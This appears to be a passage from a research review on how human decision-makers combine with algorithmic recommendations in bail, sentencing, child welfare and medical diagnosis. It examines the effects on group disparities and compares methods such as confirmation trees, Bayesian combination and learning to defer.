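If the school uses the algorithm's forecasts directly, it has to choose between equal treatment and accuracy. If the tutor decides with the help of the forecasts, the algorithm that uses group membership is better on both counts. Leaving group membership out makes the difference between the groups 20 points instead of 12, though this is no larger than when the tutor decides alone.

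Gillis and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs in general with enough data, unless no evidence can change the decision-maker's belief. But the direction depends on the kind of bias. If the tutor had believed that the groups differed by only 1 point, the group-aware algorithm would have widened the difference. A tutor who disliked group 2 might not treat its members any better after learning how well they do. And if the past scores resulted from discrimination, the group-aware algorithm would reproduce that discrimination.

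### What happened when people could see gender

Gillis and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on a six-question maths test. For each test-taker, participants saw age, gender and education, together with the average score of similar people. Depending on the condition, "similar" meant everyone, people in the same age range, or people with the same age range and education. For each of these definitions, one condition averaged men and women together and another averaged them separately. Participants earned more for accurate guesses.

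Women had done slightly better than men, but participants who saw the combined averages predicted higher scores for men under every definition of "similar". When participants saw separate averages, the difference between their predictions for men and women was too small to distinguish from zero.

These preliminary results fit the model less well than they seem to. Fewer of the women than the men had a college degree, and participants apparently misjudged how education relates to scores for each sex. The model compares men and women of the same age and education, and in that comparison, participants given combined averages rated the two about equally. Separate averages made participants rate women higher, which made their guesses more accurate but widened the gap between their guesses for men and women with similar profiles.

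Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a larger experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. Some had no AI, some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, and some had a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. All participants could see both characteristics.

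Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias, while the generic AI turned the bias for women into a bias against them. The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The fair AI also neither strengthened nor weakened the effect of their stated preferences, such as wanting to hire men, which influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions.

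The model of Gillis and colleagues doesn't predict that leaving out gender would reduce gender bias. The results may differ because Gaudeul and colleagues gave participants more information than a group-blind number. They told participants that relying on the fair AI would keep them from discriminating, and showed them that the AI treated gender as irrelevant.

### More precise predictions can expose a bias

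Better predictions can widen the gap between two groups even if they are equally accurate for both. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) studies what happens when a biased person uses predictions that contain random errors.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan when the predicted risk of default is above 50%, and a loan officer adds 10 points to the prediction for every minority applicant. With perfect predictions, the officer would approve a white applicant with a true risk of 45% and refuse a minority applicant with the same risk. With noisy predictions, the officer sometimes approves the minority applicant because the prediction is too low. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the officer refuses 69% of minority applicants with this risk and 31% of white ones. If a better model cuts the standard deviation to 2.5 points, the refusal rates become 98% and 2%.

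Other applicants gain from the better model. For people with a true risk of 35%, the difference in refusal rates falls from 24 percentage points to 2. The overall effect therefore depends on how many applicants are close to the cutoff.

Khan assumes that the officer's bias doesn't change when the predictions improve, which is more plausible in the first months than over several years. In a later paper, summarised in the John Deutsch Institute's *JDI Policy Insight* (2026), Khan recommends that organisations review the whole decision procedure whenever a model improves substantially.

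### Knowing more about some people than about others

Joint decisions can also become unequal without any bias if people have better private information about one group. Suppose an algorithm makes 20 errors per 100 patients in each of two groups. A doctor who speaks the language of group 1 learns something decisive about 10 of the 20 patients the algorithm gets wrong in that group, but only 2 of the 20 in group 2. If the doctor overrules the algorithm in exactly these cases, errors fall to 10 in group 1 and 18 in group 2.

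Nobody is worse off than with the algorithm alone, so taking away the doctor's discretion would harm group 1 without helping group 2. An interpreter could help group 2. But suppose the doctor also misreads patients in group 2 and overrules the algorithm 10 times, 4 of them correctly. The doctor then corrects 4 of the algorithm's errors but adds 6 new ones, for a total of 22. In that case, group 2 would be better off if the doctor always followed the algorithm.

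The evidence for such differences is indirect. Schechtman and colleagues suggest that students reveal some facts only to an adviser they trust, and advisers may build trust more easily with some students than with others. Private information could also help a disadvantaged group more than others, for example if its members rarely see a doctor and so have less complete records.

The emergency-room results described earlier pool all patients, and the advising results pool all students, so neither shows whether the experts knew more about some groups than others. Researchers could run ExpertTest separately for each group, but small groups might not have enough matched pairs for a clear result.

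The John Deutsch Institute summary recommends that organisations log who overrides a recommendation and why, and check how the overrides are distributed across groups. Organisations can't tell from such a log whether overrides reflect knowledge or favouritism unless it also includes outcomes. In the language example, the doctor overruled the algorithm five times as often for group 1, and every override was correct. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians said they preferred Italian ones. Both nationalities saw the same six facts about each applicant and had no private information about them, though their preferences might look like better knowledge of their own group.

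### When people make an algorithm's choices fairer

At Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters and an algorithm together chose a more balanced set of candidates than either did alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 job openings for which recruiters contacted suitable people from a database of CVs. An algorithm suggested 100 candidates for each opening, and recruiters could skip the list or use it before searching the database themselves.

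The researchers divided a woman's chance of being selected by a man's, so 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the algorithm's top suggestions, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.85 for recruiters who used it. Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates they took from it and 0.88 for those they then found themselves.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the list first benefited the recruiters' own searches. They may be right, but recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the search. Those openings may have had more women among the suitable candidates, and the algorithm's own suggestions for them were slightly more balanced. The comparison between the recruiters and the algorithm is more convincing because it uses the same openings, and for those the recruiters contacted a more balanced group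 than the algorithm had suggested. The portal also hides names, photos and gender, so recruiters had less chance to apply their own beliefs about women than participants in the other experiments did.

Machine advice can also make people fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without professional experience to grant or deny parole. The researchers used each criminal record for both men and women and for both Black and white defendants, so that differences in the records couldn't explain unequal decisions. Participants showed less sex and ethnic bias when they saw AI recommendations with a display of the AI's possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. Adding the display to the recommendations improved fairness only marginally. The researchers had balanced the recommendations and generated the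 bias figures at random, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a real biased system.

Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, tried to teach people to decide fairly without continued help. They chose 99 participants who had earlier favoured white people when estimating incomes or men when assessing credit risks. For about half of them, a program estimated each person's decision criteria from their answers and calculated a fairer version. It then showed the participant both versions side by side, with examples of people they should have judged differently. The other participants saw only how often they had judged each group favourably, such as 25.4% of the time for white people and 12.2% for others.

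Unfairness fell for many participants in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The guidance led more people to reconsider what fairness means, although 9 of the 49 who received it ended up less sure. The experiment had no control group without feedback, and the researchers had selected participants for their high bias scores. Some of those scores were probably high by chance and would have fallen on a second test anyway. Yang and colleagues had also told everyone to select equal shares of the two groups they were choosing from, and offered a bonus for being accurate and fair. Clear instructions and a reward may therefore explain as much of the improvement as the feedback or the guidance.

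## What have courts, child welfare offices and clinics found about group disparities?

Advice from an algorithm has widened gaps between groups in some settings and narrowed them in others. The racial gap in bail decisions grew after Kentucky recommended that judges release most defendants without money bail. At a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, workers who could override a risk score investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than the score alone would have. These results can be reconciled because the Kentucky study compared judges' decisions before and after the change, while the hotline study compared workers' decisions with those based on the score alone.

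### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's pretrial risk tool was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, including ones about other pending charges (7 points), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2 points) and earlier felony convictions (1 point) (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). A court officer added up the points and told the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set bail without requiring money for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could still require money if they gave a brief reason. About 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but before that judges had set bail without money in only 32% of them.

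*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. Lenient bail became much more common for defendants with a recommendation and hardly changed for those without one. The law did not change the tool's calculations, and before it, judges already consulted the risk level in about 80% of cases. Most of the change therefore came from the recommendation rather than from new information about risk.

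In another version of the paper, Albright split 142,089 cases by race. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were 10 points more likely to receive it, and the gap appeared even between defendants with identical scores.

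The checklist itself affected the two groups differently, because Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4 against 5.3 for white defendants). If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual difference, across all risk levels, was 9.3 points. Kentucky's joint decisions were less equal than both the judges' decisions before the law and the decisions the rule alone would have produced. Even so, Black defendants received lenient bail more often than they would have without the recommendation.

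These figures show that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants, but not that individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright let the law's effect vary by judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original difference came from differences between judges. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few the share is above 30%. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less in response to the law, for defendants of both races.

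An invented example with two judges shows how this produces a statewide gap:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail before | Lenient bail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 900 | 100 | 30% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 300 | 300 | 30% | 35% |

Each judge treats Black and white defendants the same. But across the two courts, the rate of lenient bail rises from 30% to 46% for white defendants and from 30% to 39% for Black defendants, because most white defendants appear before the judge whose decisions changed more.

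The result for the defendants is the same under either explanation, but the remedy differs. In this example, training judges to treat similar defendants alike would not narrow the gap, but persuading the second judge to follow the recommendation more often would close it.

Individual bias may still have played a part. An earlier analysis, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), covered 383,080 decisions about male defendants. Its slides show that differences between judges explained most of the new gap for low-risk defendants but not for moderate-risk ones. For the moderate-risk group, the same judge seemed to respond differently to the same risk level depending on the defendant's race. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found a similar pattern in an online experiment with members of the public. Those who saw a risk score raised their predictions more for Black defendants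 and lowered them more for white defendants. The participants had no voters or colleagues to worry about, so the pressures of a judge's job can't explain this result.

### Why judges may respond differently

A judge who releases someone can be blamed if that person commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a person in jail would have behaved well. Albright uses this asymmetry in a simple model of why a recommendation changes decisions. The judge sets lenient bail when

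P(m) × c(m) < P(d) × c(d).

P(m) is the chance that a defendant given lenient bail will miss court or be arrested again, and c(m) is how much that would hurt the judge. P(d) is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and c(d) is how bad the judge considers that. A recommendation to be lenient lowers c(m), because the judge can share the blame with the legislature.

Suppose P(m) is 20% and c(m) is 5, so the expected loss from leniency is 1. Money bail has a 60% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which is a loss of 1, so its expected loss is 0.6 and the judge requires money bail. If the recommendation halves the blame to 2.5, the expected loss from leniency falls to 0.5, and the judge sets lenient bail. If another judge agrees about the defendant's risk but expects the recommendation to reduce the blame only to 4, the expected loss from leniency is 0.8, and that judge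 still requires money bail.

Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may expect less political protection from a recommendation. This would fit the data, but so would other explanations. Counties with more Black defendants also tend to be larger, and the relationship between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether a county is rural. Judges in cities may ignore recommendations for reasons unrelated to race.

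### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for low-risk defendants convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants whose offences qualified for the score with defendants whose offences didn't, before and after its introduction.

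Judges considered the score but often went against it. Defendants just below the low-risk cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. Overall incarceration stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Across the state, the Black–white gap in sentencing did not detectably change, though the estimates can't rule out a moderate increase in the gap in sentence length. But among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and their relative sentence length rose by about 17%. Only the increase in sentence length is significant at the 5% level. Stevenson and Doleac attribute these changes to Black defendants'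 higher scores and to judges' greater willingness to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, report that Black defendants in Virginia received sentences about 27% longer than other defendants with the same risk score. The difference falls to 12% or 13% when the comparison also controls for the judge, a second measure of risk and the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. Neither figure shows that the score created the gap, which could have existed before Virginia adopted the score. The appendix also estimates how much the gap changed when the state introduced the score, using two, six and seven years of data, and none of the estimates is statistically significant.

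The score had a clearer effect on young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so defendants under 23 got high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges following the score's recommendations in every case. The table shows how much the chance of incarceration rose for each group relative to its comparison group.

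| | With judges' discretion | With full compliance (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, relative to white | no detectable change | 3.7 points |
| Defendants under 23, relative to older ones | 4 points | 15 points |

The simulated racial effect shrinks and loses statistical significance if low-risk defendants who would normally go to prison get a short jail sentence instead of none. The age effect is large under every definition of compliance in the simulation. Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants from most of the increase that the score would have produced.

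Whether the judges were right to be lenient towards the young depends on the purpose of sentencing. If the only aim is to lock up the people most likely to reoffend, leniency was a mistake. If younger people deserve less blame for what they do, the judges were pursuing a goal that the score didn't measure. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the published version of the study, presents the choice as a trade-off, in which strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people.

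In a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, Yi-Jen Ho found that the recommendations narrowed the difference between men's and women's sentences, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges declined it disproportionately often for Black offenders, whose jail terms were on average a month longer than those of similar white offenders. Stevenson and Doleac had found no significant racial difference in who received alternatives within the low-risk group, only among defendants with higher scores. The two studies used different samples and methods, and neither result rules out the other.

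Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending, because 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted the tool's recommendation of an alternative to jail, compared with about 26% when the judge chose jail instead. These figures can't establish that conclusion because they don't separate two possible explanations. Jail may have made people more likely to reoffend, but judges may also have jailed people who were more dangerous in ways the tool couldn't see, in which case the higher rate would partly reflect good judgement.

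*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimates how often judges and Virginia's separate pretrial tool wrongly classify defendants as likely to fail before trial. Both make this mistake more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the difference is larger for judges. The study warns that such tools may entrench or worsen racial inequality. That concern is reasonable if the baseline is equal treatment, but if the baseline is the judges' existing decisions, the same estimates suggest that following the tool more closely could reduce the inequality.

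### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether the judge would see a risk assessment tool, whereas the studies in Kentucky and Virginia had to reconstruct what judges would have done without one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from the Dane County trial. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It does not use race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

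The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge didn't see it:

| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge and tool agreed | 70% | 76% |
| Judge was more lenient than the tool | 21% | 17% |
| Judge was harsher than the tool | 9% | 7% |

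The judge's decisions moved slightly closer to the tool's recommendations, but the judge required cash bail about as often as before. It is hard to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it. This is called the selective labels problem, and randomisation provides a way around it.

Suppose there are 100 people in each half of the trial. They were assigned at random, so the number who would return to court if released should be about the same in both halves. Without the tool, the judge releases 75 people, of whom 63 return and 12 don't. With it, the judge releases 73, of whom 62 return and 11 don't. There is one fewer wrongful release with the tool, but one more person who would have returned must have faced unnecessary bail, so the total number of errors is unchanged. This calculation doesn't require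 knowing how many people in either half would have returned, because that number cancels out.

In the real data, the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The tool alone did worse than the judge at classifying people who would miss court or commit a violent crime, whether or not the judge saw its advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for this comparison, because the outcome was missing when the judge was harsher than the tool. The disagreements in the table help to keep the range narrow, because the judge more often released someone for whom the tool recommended bail, and the outcome was then visible.

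The tool's main fault was recommending cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. This may be partly due to where its designers set the threshold rather than to poor predictions. Someone who considers a new violent crime much worse than unnecessary bail might accept more false alarms than someone who weights the two errors equally. The trial therefore shows that this tool, with this rule for turning scores into recommendations, did not improve on the judge. It doesn't rule out that another algorithm could, and Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations for New York used a different model and different rules.

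The first version of the paper, from March 2024, also reported that the tool recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white arrestees than for white ones. Judges could reduce that gap by relaxing the tool's recommendations, but only if they did so at least as often for non-white arrestees as for white ones. In Kentucky, however, Black defendants benefited less from leniency.

### The child-abuse hotline

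In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers see a score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records, when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. They also know what the caller said.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found evidence that workers use this information. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Holstein and colleagues note that workers mainly avoided errors of omission, where relying on the score alone would have left a report uninvestigated. In later interviews, however, workers said they were unsure what information the score already included, which makes it hard for them to avoid counting the same facts twice.

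*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of the hotline's decisions. If decisions had followed the score alone, the share of reported children who were investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the difference was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered a family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the score's limitations.

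The county then disputed the data behind the figures and sent the researchers an updated dataset with different processing steps. The researchers repeated their analysis and again found that the score alone would have produced a larger racial gap than the workers did, though some smaller results changed.

The repeated analysis doesn't settle what "the score alone" should mean. The county designed the tool to advise workers, so researchers have to imagine a rule that turns scores into decisions, and the size of the gap depends on that rule. The following figures are invented and assume 100 Black and 100 white children:

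| Investigate if the score is at least | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |

The scores are the same in each row. A stricter threshold halves the difference between the groups' investigation rates but raises the ratio, making Black children twice as likely as white children to be investigated, up from 1.4 times. The stricter rule would therefore seem fairer to a researcher who reported only differences and less fair to one who reported only ratios.

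A smaller gap in investigation rates may also be good or bad for the children involved. An investigation is a serious intrusion on a family that has done nothing wrong, but it can protect a child in danger. If workers had narrowed the gap by overlooking Black children at real risk, they would have failed to protect those children, and investigation rates alone wouldn't show this.

In *Better Together?*, a randomised trial of another child welfare tool, Grimon and Mills (2025) measured what happened to children when workers saw the risk score for some reports and not for others. Access to the score reduced injuries serious enough for hospital care and narrowed racial disparities. The trial therefore shows that a tool can make human decisions more equal than they would be without it. Cheng and colleagues' Allegheny study supports a different claim, that human decisions can be more equal than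 a tool's.

### Skin disease on light and dark skin

Doctors using an AI system can become more accurate for every group of patients while the accuracy gap between groups grows. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this by showing photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, who suggested diagnoses with and without help from an image-recognition system.

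Without help, the dermatologists were right in 38% of cases and the primary care physicians in 19%. Both groups were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The researchers had designed the system to perform fairly across skin tones, and its advice raised the accuracy of both groups by more than a third. But the gap between light and dark skin widened among primary care physicians, though not among dermatologists.

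The system's fairness therefore didn't carry over to the primary care physicians' decisions. One possible reason is that they had less experience of how diseases look on dark skin and so found it harder to recognise when a suggestion was right. This explanation requires no ill will towards any patient, and it would also fit the dermatologists' results, since specialists should be better at checking a suggestion against the picture.

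The choice of baseline also matters for patients with dark skin. If the system improves accuracy by 10 points on light skin and 5 points on dark skin, withholding it would restore the smaller gap but leave both groups with worse diagnoses. A clinic would do better to keep the system and find out why the advice helps less on dark skin. The experiment used only photographs, whereas a doctor in a clinic could also ask questions or order a test.

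Average results can hide disparities between groups. In Agarwal and colleagues' study of radiologists, for example, AI advice had a near-zero average effect, but a gap between patient groups could still have grown if the gains were mostly in one group's cases and the losses in another's.

### Why the findings point in different directions

The table compares the gap under the joint decisions with the gap under each alternative. "Wider" means that the team's decisions were less equal.

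| Setting | What differs between groups | Team compared with humans alone | Team compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, by race | share receiving lenient bail | wider | wider |
| Virginia sentencing, by race | incarceration | no detectable change | possibly narrower |
| Virginia sentencing, by age | incarceration | wider | narrower |
| Allegheny hotline, by race | share investigated | not the main comparison | narrower |
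| Skin disease, primary care physicians | diagnostic accuracy | wider | wider |

The first comparison matters to a court considering whether to introduce a tool, and the second to a court deciding how strictly its judges should follow one. The score left young defendants in Virginia worse off, but the judges' freedom to ignore it prevented most of the harm.

The results also depend on how similar the tool's own recommendations are across groups. In Kentucky, the rule alone would have treated the two races fairly similarly, so judges added to the gap by responding to it unevenly. The score used in Allegheny would have produced a large gap on its own, so workers had room to reduce the gap by departing from the score. Giving people more discretion could therefore help in one place and do harm in the other, even if the people were equally fair-minded.

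The judges and child welfare workers also differed in what they could see and what they would be blamed for. Kentucky's judges made bail decisions within minutes, during a phone call with a court officer, and later had to face voters. Allegheny's workers had listened to the caller, which gave them a better reason to depart from a score based on old records. These differences probably contributed to the results, but the studies also differed in their tools, laws and populations, so they can't show how much each difference mattered.

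Most of these tools are far simpler than current AI. Kentucky's checklist needs only addition, and Virginia's sentencing score dates from the early 2000s. A more accurate model might give people fewer good reasons to override it. But Kentucky's judges changed their behaviour when they began receiving recommendations, even though the predictions stayed the same, so better predictions alone would not remove such uneven responses.

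Ben-Michael and colleagues also had a large language model make bail decisions for the cases in the Wisconsin trial, and it classified people less accurately than the judge did. That result dates from 2024, and the model is now several generations old. Their method works for any algorithm whose decisions researchers can calculate for the old cases, so they could repeat the test with a current model without putting anyone at risk. The test would compare the model's decisions with the judge's, for each racial group if there are enough cases, but it would not show for which defendants a judge would follow the model's advice.

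## Which ways of combining human and machine judgement work better?

Teams often make fewer errors when people don't have to decide whether to trust a model's advice. A rule can combine separate human and machine answers, or a program can send each case to the person or the model, whichever is more likely to be right. Both approaches have done well in tests, but most of these tests used recorded or simulated human decisions, and the approaches don't always beat the model alone.

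### Asking a second person instead of giving advice

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

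The difference comes from how each procedure settles disagreements. On average, the first person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. The table applies Berger and colleagues' reported average rates to these 34 cases.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
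|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

People who had already answered mostly kept their own answer after seeing the AI's, even when their own was wrong. When the AI was right, a second person with no earlier answer to defend chose its answer twice as often. The second person was also worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but those were less common.

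The last row shows that, on average, the tree does no better than the AI alone, so there is no complementarity on average. Results varied by dataset: the tree increased the lead over the AI where people with advice had already beaten it, and narrowed the gap where they had fallen short.

The tree also uses more labour, because it needed the second person in 20% to 49% of cases. It did 6 to 17 points better than advice when that person came from the most accurate third, but 1 to 3 points worse when they came from the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore save its senior doctors for disagreements. But the researchers built their trees from recorded answers, so nobody worked as a tiebreaker, and a doctor who knows that every case is disputed might decide differently.

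### When two people should overrule a machine

The tree overrules the AI only when both people independently give the other answer. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all three make errors independently, the tree's gain in accuracy over the AI is

p²(1 − q) − (1 − p)²q.

Suppose each person is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. In 100 cases, the AI makes 15 mistakes. Both people are right in 64% of these, which corrects 9.6 mistakes. Both are wrong in 4% of the 85 cases the AI gets right, which spoils 3.4 answers. The tree's accuracy is therefore 91.2%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same two people correct 3.2 mistakes but spoil 3.8 right answers, so the AI would do better alone.

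Real errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose both people are right on only 40% of the mistakes made by the 85%-accurate AI, and both are wrong on 8% of its right answers. Per 100 cases, they then correct 6 mistakes on average but overturn 6.8 right answers, so the team is slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of six datasets, found something similar. The machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six, even where the machine was only slightly better than a single person. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 percentage points, with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It is therefore a good replacement for a panel when an organisation requires a person to approve every decision.

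An organisation can also adjust which errors the tree makes by changing how readily the machine flags cases. If the machine flags every scan, one person's "yes" is enough to flag a scan, while if it flags none, both people have to say "yes". Settings in between let a cancer clinic accept more false alarms than an investor would.

### Do explanations help?

Many designers have added explanations to a model's advice, hoping to help people recognise bad advice. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a later meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no detectable effect of explanations on team performance.

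Berger and colleagues tested the tree against 16 kinds of explanation. The tree did better than 11 of them, about as well as 2 and worse than 3. This count overstates the tree's advantage. In 3 of the 11 comparisons the tree won, people had seen highlighted words or examples but not the AI's answer. In 4 others, the chance that the tree's lead exceeded one percentage point was only 51% to 55%.

All three losses came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was far more accurate than unaided people. The second person's accuracy was close to chance. Following the AI more often would have helped these people more than a tiebreaker.

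Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma were no more accurate when they saw an explanation with the AI's answer than when they saw the answer alone. Across the datasets, explanations did not consistently help people tell right advice from wrong. Amin and colleagues note that such results have led researchers to try *cognitive forcing*, making people think about a case before they can accept the advice.

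### Weighing human and machine confidence

The tree counts votes and ignores how sure each voter is. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used both votes and confidence. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category.

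A program then learned from photographs with known answers how well each party's confidence predicted its accuracy, which categories each tended to confuse, and how closely their errors were related. For new photographs, it combined both parties' judgements to calculate the most probable answer. On the most distorted images, human-machine pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the program used all of this information, and 63.6% of the time when it ignored both parties' confidence and typical confusions. Leaving out only the human's confidence lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

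Steyvers and colleagues also derived when a mixed pair beats two humans or two machines. In their model, each party gives every possible answer an internal score. A party's *strength* is how far its score for the right answer tends to exceed its scores for wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. If the human's strength is u, the machine's is v and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the best combination has strength r, where

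r² = (u² + v² − 2uvρ) / (1 − ρ²).

For two humans or two machines of equal strength u whose scores have correlation ρ, this becomes r² = 2u² / (1 + ρ). If all parties are equally strong, a human-machine pair outperforms both a pair of humans and a pair of machines exactly when its two scores are less correlated than those of either other pair.

In the experiment, the correlations were about 0.33 between a human and a machine, 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two machines. If each human has strength 1 and each machine 1.2, the mixed pair is the strongest, with r² = (1 + 1.44 − 0.79) / 0.89 = 1.85, compared with 2 / 1.62 = 1.23 for two humans and 2.88 / 1.71 = 1.68 for two machines. The table converts these strengths into accuracy on a question with two possible answers, and adds a stronger machine.

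| | Machine strength 1.2 | Machine strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Machine alone | 80.2% | 85.6% |
| Two humans | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Two machines | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| Human and machine | 83.2% | 87.0% |

The stronger machine does slightly better when paired with a second machine than with the human. The human would again be the better partner if the correlation between human and machine fell below about 0.27. Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" only for mixed pairs that beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, so the mixed pair in the right-hand column doesn't qualify. It does meet the usual definition, which requires only that the pair beat each of its members.

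In this model, an ideal combination is never worse than its better member. The human adds nothing only when the correlation equals the weaker strength divided by the stronger, which is 0.67 in the right-hand column. A real program can do worse because it has to estimate these quantities from past cases with known answers. The program also treated all people as equally able because it had few answers from each person. Within these limits, the approach avoids the problem that Peng and colleagues identified, because it learns how the two parties' answers are correlated.

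### Sending each case to one decider

Under deferral, a program either decides a case itself or passes it to a person. In older versions, known as rejection learning, the program paid a fixed penalty for every case it passed on, so it passed on the cases it was unsure about. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the person's own loss. Their program minimises

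Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × (program's loss on case i) + sᵢ × (person's loss on case i)],

where sᵢ is 1 if the program passes on case i and 0 if it doesn't.

This changes which cases are sent to the human. Suppose a program is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, and the doctor is even worse. Under rejection learning, the program would pass these cases to the doctor because its confidence is low, but under the new objective it keeps them because the doctor would be wrong more often.

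Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a program with standard methods. They treat "defer" as one more answer, alongside the possible diagnoses. For each training case, the program's loss is

−log P(right answer) − m × log P(defer),

where P is the probability that the program gives to each option, and m is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not. They prove that the program with the lowest average loss follows the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the program's top answer.

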